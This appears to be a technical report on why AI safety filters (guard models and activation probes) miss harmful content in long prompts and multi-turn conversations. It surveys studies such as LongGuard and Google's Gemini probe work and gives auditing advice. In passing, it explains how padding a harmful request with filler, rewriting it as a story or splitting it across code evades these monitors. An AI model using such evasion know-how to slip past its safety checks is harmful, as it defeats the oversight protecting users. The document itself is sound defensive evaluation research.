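kNNGuard also has a second component, a text embedding model that ignores everything after 256 tokens. In the moderation test this did little damage, because the beginning, middle and end of the long prompts were about equally informative. In another test, the filter had to check whether a document supported an answer, and truncation removed the answer from every long input. Yet lifting the limit didn't help, because the embedding model was near chance even on short inputs that it read in full. An auditor who finds truncation has found a defect, but it may not be what causes the errors.

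### Fifteen guard configurations up to 32,768 words

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured the effect of length on guard models. It placed each of about 15,200 labelled prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks in text from Wikipedia. The resulting inputs had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the labelled passage at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. To keep the filler harmless, the researchers dropped any extract that one of several guard models flagged.

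The evaluation covered 13 guard models in 15 configurations, because two Qwen3Guard models have both a strict and a loose setting. Average recall on harmful inputs fell from 73.1% at 256 words to 23.0% at 32,768 words. The table shows four guards that behaved differently.

| Guard | Recall on harmful inputs, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Recall on safe inputs, shortest to longest | Unreadable outputs at 32,768 words |
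|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 81.1% to 79.9% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 92.1% to 98.3% | 0.0% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 92.1% to 85.0% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 83.8% to 56.9% | 39.7% |

WildGuard had one of the highest scores at 256 words, but at 32,768 words it caught only 2 of 2,200 harmful inputs. A team that chose its guard from short benchmarks could easily have picked it. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest model in the test, lost only 15 points. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the much smaller PolyGuard still caught 74.4% of harmful inputs at 16,384 words.

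Average performance falls steadily with length, but some individual guards don't follow this pattern. NemotronGuard V2 did better at 32,768 words than at 4,096, and NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 also recovered slightly at the longest lengths. A team therefore can't test its own guard at two lengths and assume that performance changes steadily between them.

Average recall on safe inputs barely changed. The paper's text gives a fall of 1.3 points, although the figures in its table average to a rise of 1.3. Individual configurations changed in opposite directions, with eleven flagging fewer safe inputs at the greatest length than at the shortest and four flagging more. Those four were also the ones that often produced outputs with no readable verdict. Chen and colleagues counted each unreadable output as an error, so it was scored as a miss on a harmful input and a false alarm on a safe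 one. A product that blocks whenever it can't read the verdict would miss fewer harmful inputs than were counted here, but it would also block many harmless ones. An auditor should report unreadable outputs separately and find out what the product does with them.

Llama Guard 3's false positive rate fell from 7.9% to 1.8% while its recall collapsed. Part of the lost recall may therefore come from a general drop in its scores, which a lower threshold for long inputs could offset. An AUC for each length can show how large that part is, which verdicts at a single threshold can't. Ronchetti measured the AUC in kNNGuard and found it near chance, so no threshold would have helped there.

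### Repeating the harmful passage

To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues made a second set of inputs in which copies of the harmful passage replaced the filler. These inputs grow longer without becoming less harmful.

| Version | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Harmful passage repeated to full length | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

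The first row starts higher than the earlier average because it leaves out the two loose Qwen3Guard settings. If length alone caused the misses, the guard models should have missed the repeated passages about as often as the padded ones. The researchers conclude that dilution caused most of the misses and length caused the rest.

Repeating a passage does not fully isolate the effect of length. A 100-word passage repeated to 32,768 words occurs about 328 times, and the guard has to react to only one copy. At 256 words, the repeated version already scores 9.4 points higher than the equally long version with filler, so the extra copies or the missing filler must help. That help could hide some of the harm done by length, so 17.9 points is probably a low estimate of the harm. The researchers also repeated only harmful passages, not harmless ones, so the results don't show how often the guards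 flag long, repetitive text regardless of its content.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding length without adding evidence. They gave language models short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens that the models couldn't attend to. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions still fell from 62.8% to 41.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.8% to 42.0% for Mistral 7B. Blank space before a problem also lowered accuracy, even though the facts and the question stayed next to each other.

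Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are built on these two model families, so length itself may well harm guards too. But solving a problem is a different task from labelling a text, so confirming this would require running the same control on the guards. The base models' advertised context limits don't explain most of the losses. Mistral's limit is 32,000 tokens, which an input of 32,768 words exceeds, but WildGuard had already fallen to 13.7% at 4,096 words. Llama's limit is 128,000 tokens, far more than any of the inputs.

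*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* provides evidence for dilution beyond repetition. It asked general-purpose models to list the harmful sentences in a mixture of harmful and harmless ones. At a constant length, Llama 3's recall rose with the share of harmful sentences. Recall fell when the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones the same.

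The kind of filler matters somewhat. Chen and colleagues tested six of the guards on a smaller sample of passages, replacing the English Wikipedia text with chat logs, program code or Chinese Wikipedia articles. Recall fell by 41 points with chat logs, 35 with code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia, compared with about 50 for the same guards with English Wikipedia. Recall was also 2 to 4 points higher with filler on the same topic as the passage than with random filler. Neither result suggests that the guards were reacting only to an encyclopedic style.

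### How filler takes attention from the passage

A guard model gives its verdict after the last token of its input. At that point, each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens so far. Suppose a harmful passage has $n$ tokens, the rest of the input has $m$, and a head gives each token in the passage $r$ times as much attention as each token outside it. The passage's share of the head's attention is

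$$A=\frac{n\,r}{n\,r+m}$$

With a 100-token passage and $r=20$, the share is 91% when there are 200 other tokens and 6% when there are 30,000. The head's weighting of passage tokens relative to filler tokens is the same in both cases, and the share falls because there is more filler.

Chen and colleagues measured this share in six guards, averaged over all heads. As filler lengthened the input from 256 to 32,768 words, the share fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value. When they repeated the harmful passage instead, the share rose. They also measured the logit margin, the model's raw score for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe". The margin fell in all six guards with filler, but stayed about the same or rose slightly in most of them with repetition.

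Across the six guards and eight lengths, lower attention to the passage correlated with a lower margin (0.65 after adjusting for length), and a lower margin correlated with lower recall (0.83). The second correlation is nearly guaranteed, because the verdict depends on which raw score is higher. The first could partly reflect differences between guards, since a better guard might have both more attention on the passage and a higher margin. The researchers describe these correlations as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of cause.

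Interventions on the model's attention give stronger evidence. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, restricting attention to the harmful passage and the guard's own instructions raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Leaving the same amount of random filler visible instead of the passage lowered recall to 24.0%, so the improvement came from keeping the passage and not from shortening the input. The model still flagged 24.0% of these inputs even though the visible filler was harmless, so some flags on long inputs may have little to do with the harmful passage.

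The 47.8% is higher than the recall of roughly 40% that the main results imply for these guards at these lengths, so the intervention probably used a different sample or scoring method.

The 5% of attention heads that attended most to the passage supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received. These heads exist in the base models too, and guard training mostly made them stronger. Multiplying the attention to the passage by eight in a selected 5% of heads raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Hiding the filler raised recall by much more, 22 points, so these heads account for only part of the failure.

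### The effect of position

Two inputs with the same length and the same share of harmful text can still get different verdicts depending on where that text appears. The appendix of *LongGuard* compares passages at the start and end of the input with passages at three positions in between.

| Type of input | Advantage of the ends at 256 words | Advantage of the ends at 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
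| User prompts | 6.7 points | 30.9 points |
| Model responses | 0.1 points | 17.9 points |

In prompts, the guards did well when the harmful passage was at either end. In responses, they did best when it came first, and the last position was no better than the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the markers around each turn draw attention to nearby text, but they didn't test this. At 32,768 words, recall for passages at the end of a prompt fell from 55.5% to 31.3%. The drop may be due to truncation in some guards, or to the unreadable outputs that became common at this length.

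The effect of position varied by guard. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, NemotronReasoning scored 44 points higher when the harmful text was at the ends of the input than when it was in the middle, but position made little difference to GPT-OSS-SafeGuard or PolyGuard. It also made little difference to WildGuard and ShieldGemma, because they missed nearly all the harmful text in every position.

The position of the harmful text therefore affects the headline result. Most guards did worst when it was away from the ends of the input, as it is in three of the benchmark's five positions. If every harmful passage had been at the start or the end, the average fall would have been smaller, at least up to 16,384 words. Anyone comparing published recall figures for long inputs should first check where the harmful text was.

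### Checking the text in chunks

Chunked detection splits the input into pieces, runs the guard on each piece and flags the whole input if any piece is flagged. A 50-word passage makes up 0.15% of a 32,768-word document but about 20% of a 256-word chunk.

Chen and colleagues tried chunks of 64 to 512 words and a second repair, which sharpens the guard's attention. For both repairs, they first ran the guard on the whole input and kept any "unsafe" verdict. If the verdict was "safe", they applied the repair with the setting that had worked best on separate development data for that guard, input length and input type. The table gives averages for six guards, and F1 combines precision and recall on harmful inputs.

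| Measure | Unmodified guard | Chunked detection | Sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, *LongGuard* test inputs | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| False positive rate, same inputs | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| F1, padded responses from Qwen3GuardTest | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| False positive rate, same inputs | 26.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| Recall, prompts filled with harmful example dialogues | 73.6% | 100.0% | 79.8% |
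| Recall, harmful request inside generated harmless text | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Text processed at 32,768 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

Chunking gave the largest gains, but they varied widely by model. Averaged over five benchmarks, it raised NemotronGuard V3's score by 40 points and left PolyGuard's unchanged. Its perfect recall on prompts full of harmful dialogues is weak evidence of accuracy, because nearly every chunk contains something harmful and the test has no harmless inputs.

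The main drawback is false positives. On the *LongGuard* test, the repaired guards flagged 294 of every 1,000 safe inputs, up from 169. The F1 score still looks acceptable because 58% of the benchmark's inputs are harmful. If one input in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the same guards would raise nearly 300 false alarms for each harmful input they received.

More chunks mean more chances of a mistake. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability $q$, and errors on different chunks are independent, the false positive rate for $N$ chunks is

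$$1-(1-q)^N$$

Keeping the false positive rate at 1% for a 64-chunk document requires a $q$ of about 0.00016, or one false alarm in 6,400 chunks. In *LongGuard*, the document false positive rate with 512-word chunks rose from 14.2% for one chunk to 34.9% for 64. By the same formula, that increase corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.4% for each added chunk of filler. With 64-word chunks, the document rate reached 75.5% at the greatest length.

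Results on real documents may be worse, because the researchers had already removed all the filler that their screening guards flagged. Small pieces also lack context that could show an alarming sentence is harmless. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Llama 3 called 71% of a hate-speech dataset hateful when it judged sentences one at a time, although the true share was 38%. It came closer to 38% when given many sentences together.

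A chunk boundary can also cut a harmful passage in two. A common remedy, which *AprielGuard* (2025) used to test Llama Prompt Guard 2 on long texts, is to overlap neighbouring chunks and take the highest score from any chunk. Overlap doesn't help when the harmful meaning depends on two distant parts of a document, which is a reason to keep the run on the whole input as well.

Before adopting chunked detection, a team should choose the chunk size and threshold using long harmless documents from its own product. It should also compare chunking with the unmodified guard, lowering the guard's threshold until both have the same false positive rate. If the unmodified guard then catches as many harmful inputs, chunking adds computation without improving detection.

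### Sharpening selected attention heads

The other repair changes an attention head's temperature, which controls how evenly the head spreads its attention. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) explains that lowering the temperature always concentrates attention. In the formula above, a temperature of $\tau$ replaces $r$ with $r^{1/\tau}$. If $r$ is 20 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the new ratio is 400, and the passage's share among 30,000 other tokens rises from 6% to 57%.

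This works only for heads that already favour the harmful passage. If a head gives the passage half as much attention as the filler, the same change reduces the ratio from 0.5 to 0.25. Chen and colleagues therefore sharpened only the 1% to 10% of heads that most consistently favoured the labelled passages across all lengths. Once they had chosen the heads, they could run the repaired guard on new text without knowing where the harmful passage was.

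Sharpening takes less compute than chunking and raised false positives less on the *LongGuard* test. On the padded responses, it lowered the false positive rate from 26.3% to 20.4%. Since sharpening never overturns a readable "unsafe" verdict, the drop probably came from outputs that were unreadable on the first run and readable on the second.

It recovers less on very long inputs, though. At 32,768 words, the best single setting raised the average F1 from 40.2 to 56.2, while 256-word chunks raised it to 78.1. It also requires access to the model's attention, so a team that uses a guard through another company's service can only use chunking.

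### Is this shortcut learning?

A learned shortcut that treats texts as harmless based on length alone does not explain the guards' results. With that shortcut, they should have missed the repeated passages about as often as the padded ones, but they still caught 67.5% of the repeated passages at 32,768 words. Hiding the filler also restored much of the lost recall, and moving a passage changed the verdict while the length stayed the same.

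Eleven of the 15 configurations flagged fewer safe inputs as length increased. This could reflect a length cue, with guards treating long texts as harmless, or dilution, with filler weakening the influence of alarming words in a harmless passage. The 17.9-point fall with repetition could come from a length cue, unfamiliar lengths or inputs that exceed the model's limit. *LongGuard* doesn't examine whether length predicted the label in the guards' training data, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

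Dilution therefore better explains most of the failure. It is related to shortcut learning but distinct from it, because the guard may use the intended feature and still fail to detect it among thousands of other tokens. Held-out tests on short texts reveal neither problem.

Correcting a guard's reliance on length requires different training data from teaching it to find brief harmful passages in long texts. Matching the lengths of harmful and harmless examples removes the length cue, but if all the examples are short, the guard gets no training in finding such passages. Adding long examples may not be enough either. The training data for *AprielGuard* includes sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, but a guard can label a long text correctly without searching it if the harm runs all the way through. The training set needs long inputs in which only a sentence or two is harmful, at varied positions,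 and harmless inputs of the same length and kind.

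## Probes on long prompts: how token scores are combined

A guard model learns how to weight its input tokens, so its developers can discover dilution only by testing. Developers of a probe choose the rule that combines the token scores and can use simple arithmetic to work out how it will behave at any prompt length.

A probe gives each token a score, with higher scores for stronger evidence of harm. A filter makes one decision per prompt, so a pooling rule combines the token scores into a single number, which the filter compares with the threshold. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for most of the rules below. The moving average comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues). Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens.

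| Pooling rule | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ |
| Attention weighting | $\frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |
| Moving average | $\max_j m_j$, where $m_j=\alpha s_j+(1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$ |
| Maximum over windows of $k$ tokens | $\max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t}s_j$ |

In attention weighting, the probe computes a second number $a_j$ from each token's activations to set how much that token counts. In the moving average, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades.

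### Two ways to fail on a long prompt

Suppose every token in a 50-token harmful passage scores +8, every harmless token scores −1, and the filter flags anything above zero. With 150 harmless tokens around the passage, the mean is 1.25 and the filter flags the prompt. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the mean is

$$\frac{50\times 8-900{,}000\times 1}{900{,}050}\approx-0.9995$$

A prompt with no harmful passage would score −1, so the passage barely changes the score. The passage stops triggering the filter once the prompt contains 400 harmless tokens.

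Attention weighting can prevent this, but only if it gives the harmful passage enough weight. To keep the average above zero, each harmful token needs about 2.4 times the weight of a harmless one when there are 950 harmless tokens, and 2,250 times when there are 900,000. Training a probe on short prompts does little to teach it the second ratio.

The maximum gives the passage +8 at any length, but a single bad token can now cause a false alarm. By the formula used earlier for chunks, if each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm over 900,000 tokens is

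$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{900{,}000}\approx 59\%$$

For a 1,000-token prompt, the same calculation, which assumes that tokens are independent, gives 0.1%. Tokens aren't independent, and a document with one false spike often has several. At the same rate per token, fewer documents would therefore contain any false spikes than if tokens were independent, though the risk still grows with length.

Windows are a compromise. The table shows the result of each rule for the passage and for a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores +8. These results assume that attention gives a +8 token 20 times the weight of a −1 token, that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that each window has 10 tokens.

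| Pooling rule | Passage among 150 harmless tokens | Passage among 900,000 | One stray token among 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention weighting | 6.83 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Moving average | 8.00 | 8.00 | 3.50 |
| Maximum over windows | 8.00 | 8.00 | −0.10 |

Only the window rule gets all three prompts right. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the moving average gives half its weight to the latest token, so one token can still trigger it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average scores over 16 tokens while training a probe for Anthropic's models, because otherwise one token with a spuriously high activation could flag a whole exchange. Averaging over a window doesn't help when a harmless passage, such as a page from a security textbook, raises the scores of many neighbouring tokens.

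### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested these rules on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in its Gemini products.

The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts (under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that turned into attacks. The test sets covered short prompts, long prompts, conversations and jailbreaks. They also included hard negatives, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw.

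To make the long prompts, the researchers had Gemini recall public code repositories related to a request, then combined the code with that request. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In these, the code came before or after an ordinary coding question. In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data, which contained only short prompts. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They explain that attacks are very rare and that they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt, but that an occasional flag on a hard negative is acceptable. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and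 kept the run with the lowest validation error.

The table shows the results for long prompts and conversations. "Test error" is the weighted average over all nine test sets.

| Filter | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Conversation attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
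| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 13.5% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Maximum, in training and use | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.35% |
| Maximum in use, attention in training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% | 21.93% |
| Window probe, selected for further tests | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 3.71% |
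| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 13.1% | 2.21% |

The results in the long-prompt columns are close to what the arithmetic predicts. The mean probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but nearly all long ones. The attention probe also failed on long prompts by missing attacks, although the paper's text describes the problem as overtriggering.

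The maximum-based probes have several heads, each with its own token scores, and add up the heads' maxima. The version that flagged 44% of harmless long prompts was trained with attention weighting and used the maximum only after training. During training, a harmless token could have a high score without causing an error as long as attention gave it little weight. Once the attention weights were removed, such tokens probably raised the maxima and caused false positives.

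The window probe takes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and uses the highest result. Its error rates on long prompts are close to those of the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train because the activations don't fit in the accelerators' memory. This comparison is rough because the long-trained probe may have had a different test set. The other probes' percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the window probe missed 7, but the long-trained probe's miss rate, 1.34% before rounding, doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231.

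Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. This experiment isn't a clean test of learning from short prompts, because the search used some long prompts to choose among designs.

### What one test-error figure hides

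The attention probe missed 203 of 231 long attacks, yet its test error is lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite or the probe that used the maximum throughout. Long attacks are only one of nine test sets, and the error is weighted to favour filters with few false alarms on ordinary traffic. A team that chose its filter by test error could pick one that anybody can bypass by pasting in a large codebase.

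The published test errors also don't match the stated weights. They can be reproduced from the table's error rates only if a missed attack has a weight of 2 instead of 5. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have the lowest error, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from second place to fourth, behind two probes. An auditor should recompute the weighted score from the separate error rates, using weights that suit the product.

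Because of random variation, the study also can't rank the best designs. The window probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of simulated repetitions of the 100-run selection, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51%. The results come from a single kind of misuse and from artificial long prompts full of code. Long legal files or novels could produce different false alarms, and a real attacker might spread a request across a document instead of inserting it in one piece.

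### Conversations and rewritten attacks

The window rule helped much less with conversations than with long prompts. Compared with the ordinary attention probe, it cut misses from 203 to 7 of 231 on long prompts, but only from 93 to 68 of 259 on conversations. False alarms on harmless conversations rose from 2 to 7 of 61, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more conversations in general. Training on long prompts didn't solve the problem either. The moving-average probe missed few attacks only because it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations.

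The synthetic conversations began with harmless or ambiguous questions and then became explicitly malicious. They test something different from padding because the harm may depend on several turns, while a harmful request surrounded by code is still complete. The training set included only 41 such conversations, so the study can't show how much more data would help.

Attacks rewritten as stories were also hard to detect. The window probe missed 42.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%, whereas each missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks. Fixing the pooling rule therefore doesn't make a probe robust to reworded attacks.

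### Comparing probes with prompted language models

All the prompted Gemini models used the same instruction. The researchers tried eight others, but none reduced both false alarms and misses on short prompts. Length affected these models too. For example, Flash Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones.

The results from Kramár and colleagues suggest that the best probes had errors similar in size to the language models' at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. They write that one version of the window probe outperformed all the language models, but their table gives that version a test error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash's and Pro's. The window probe missed 7 long attacks and Flash missed 14, a gap that could be due to chance. The comparison of test errors also somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers could tune a probe's threshold to the weights, while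 the prompted models gave only a yes or no.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade puts a filter that uses little compute in front of one that uses more, as with the probe in Claude Opus 5. The cascade in the Gemini study passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. A prompted language model classifies the prompts in between.

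The researchers report that a cascade of the window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main figure, but about 3% according to an appendix. The cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain, because the error bars overlap and the researchers compared operating points on the test data, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

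McKenzie and colleagues built a similar system to detect conversations in which mistakes could do serious harm. They sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. This worked better than either method alone, even with some language models that were weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. At a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where false alarms directly affect users.

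Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has one threshold for escalation. Any exchange that scores above it goes to a second classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. The probe therefore raised about 110 alarms for every final flag, which would be far too many for a filter that blocks users directly. The paper's analysis of probe designs cut every exchange to 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how they perform on prompts 45 times as long.

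Dilution can make the probe score an attack as clearly harmless, in which case the second stage never checks it. In the earlier example, the mean probe scores the diluted passage −0.9995 and a harmless prompt −1. A two-threshold cascade that sends scores between −0.5 and 0.5 to a language model would pass both without review. An auditor should therefore count separately the long attacks that the first stage never escalates and those that the second stage misses.

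### The best rule depends on the length and the task

Window rules don't always perform best. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, on inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens, the mean and attention probes did better overall than probes that used the maximum token score or the maximum over windows. Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text. Kramár and colleagues also found that an ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the window probe on public classification tasks with similar training and test data.

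Evidence on moderately long texts is mixed. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which concerns false statements in model answers, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUC points on one model when the output limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The prompts and the balance of labels also changed, so length may not explain the larger lead. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention pooling did worse than the mean. On one dataset, balancing the classes and penalising large weights more heavily narrowed the gap on long answers but didn't close it. If harmful evidence is rare in training, an attention probe may never learn which tokens to emphasise.

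Using the highest token score can also encourage shortcuts based on strong, simple features. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, attribute false alarms on harmless biology and chemistry to a few technical words with high scores. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so one suspicious window isn't enough to trigger an alarm.

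On chemical-weapons data and Llama 3.1, this method scored 81.0% on a version of AUC that emphasises low false positive rates, compared with 78.9% for Anthropic's 16-token method and 70.1% for the Gemini window probe. The gain over Anthropic's method is smaller than the variation between training runs, though the average also rose on two other models. The windows overlap, so one extreme token can raise 16 of them, twice as many as the rule requires. A penalty on uneven scores in harmless training examples is meant to reduce such spikes. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method still does worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms.

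### Testing the threshold at long lengths

A threshold chosen on short prompts is unreliable on long ones, because prompt length affects each pooling rule differently. An appendix to the Gemini study shows that this effect can be large. The researchers first gave a missed attack a weight of 1, which favoured higher thresholds, and later raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks.

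| Probe | Weight of a miss | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum in use, attention in training | 5 | 8.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in use, attention in training | 1 | 24.1% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 5 | 9.7% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 1 | 23.7% | 0.05% | 30.3% | 0.2% |
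| Window probe | 5 | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Window probe | 1 | 16.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The weight may also have affected which of the 100 training runs the researchers kept, so the threshold may not explain every difference. The maximum-based probe flagged 3.8% of harmless long prompts with a weight of 1 and 44.0% with a weight of 5, and it caught nearly all the long attacks either way. Its scores separated long harmful prompts from long harmless ones fairly well, but the threshold that suited short prompts was far too low for long ones. The two AlphaEvolve probes missed about the same share of short attacks as the two maximum-based probes, but the stricter AlphaEvolve probe missed 30.3% of the long attacks. These differences were not predictable from the short-prompt results.

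A validation set of short prompts may also contain too few tokens to measure the false-alarm rate that long prompts require. Under the independence assumption, a maximum-based probe needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 90 million tokens to keep false alarms at 1% on 900,000-token prompts. The study's 8,283 harmless validation prompts would contain about 8 million tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. A probe with a per-token false-alarm rate ten times too high could easily raise no false alarms on them.

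A team can test several pooling rules without rerunning the monitored model each time:

1. Collect long harmless documents of the kinds that users actually submit, and group them by length. Include code, reports, chat logs and technical material from the filter's own subject.
2. Insert harmful passages as in the moved-passage test, but vary their length too. Also split some requests across the document, since a rule that averages neighbouring tokens may miss scattered pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who hid parts of a question in separate functions of a program.
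3. Run the monitored model once on each document and save the token scores. Apply each pooling rule to the saved scores, and retrain the probe for any rule that looks promising.
4. For each length group, report misses and false alarms at the planned threshold, together with the AUC, which shows whether a separate threshold for that length could help.
5. Choose any new thresholds on one set of long documents and test them on another.

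The number of long harmless documents limits how low a false positive rate the team can claim. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 documents, but a probe with a true false positive rate of 0.37% would also flag none about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 long harmless documents with no false positives.

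## Testing filters on conversations of many turns

A filter that finds a harmful request in a long document can still fail on a conversation of the same length. In the Gemini study, the pooling rule that nearly eliminated misses on long prompts helped much less on conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a similar complaint from Anthropic that safety tests using single prompts may not reveal how an AI model behaves as a conversation develops.

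A turn is one message from one speaker, and its correct label can depend on who the speaker is. "Please send me your password" might be a suspicious message that a user has pasted in for advice, or a scam that the assistant has written for the user to send. The label can also depend on earlier turns. "Make it look as if the bank sent it" is harmless in a conversation about a bank's own newsletter, but not in one where the user is trying to steal his grandmother's savings. In some conversations no single message is harmful, and a reader can see the harmful intent only by reading several together.

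The team also has to decide whose behaviour the label describes. If a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses, the conversation contains a harmful request but no harmful help. Annotators who haven't agreed on a definition will label such conversations inconsistently.

Filters on live conversations often run again after each message or reply, so a single conversation can be classified dozens of times, while a document may be classified only once. Each additional run is another chance of a false alarm.

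### False alarms over 50 turns

When a filter scores each turn separately, false alarms add up as they do over the chunks of a document. The table applies the same formula to 50 turns, again assuming independent errors.

| False positive rate per turn | Harmless 50-turn conversations with a false flag |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 92.3% |

To keep the rate for whole conversations at 1%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one turn in 5,000.

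A filter's errors within a conversation are seldom independent. Someone writing a novel about a poisoner will use alarming words throughout, and a filter that rereads the whole conversation after each turn gets nearly the same input every time. Suppose a filter errs on 1% of turns and each conversation has 50 turns. The share of conversations with at least one error could be as low as 1%, if the filter errs on every turn of the affected conversations, or as high as 50%, if no conversation has more than one error.

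*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) presents a model that marks the user turns that contribute to an unsafe outcome. On 587 harmless but deliberately difficult conversations, the model wrongly marked 731 of 3,683 user turns (19.8%). The conversations averaged 6.3 user turns, so if the errors had been independent, about 75% of the conversations would have had at least one. Only 42.2% did, because the errors clustered, with an average of nearly three in each affected conversation.

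An auditor should measure the false positive rate on whole harmless conversations, grouped by turn count, and apply the product's blocking rule. A filter that blocks at the first flag has a different rate from one that waits for several. For harmful conversations, the auditor should also record the turn of the first flag, because a flag at turn 30 is too late to block harmful help that the assistant gave at turn 12.

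### Cues that only conversations have

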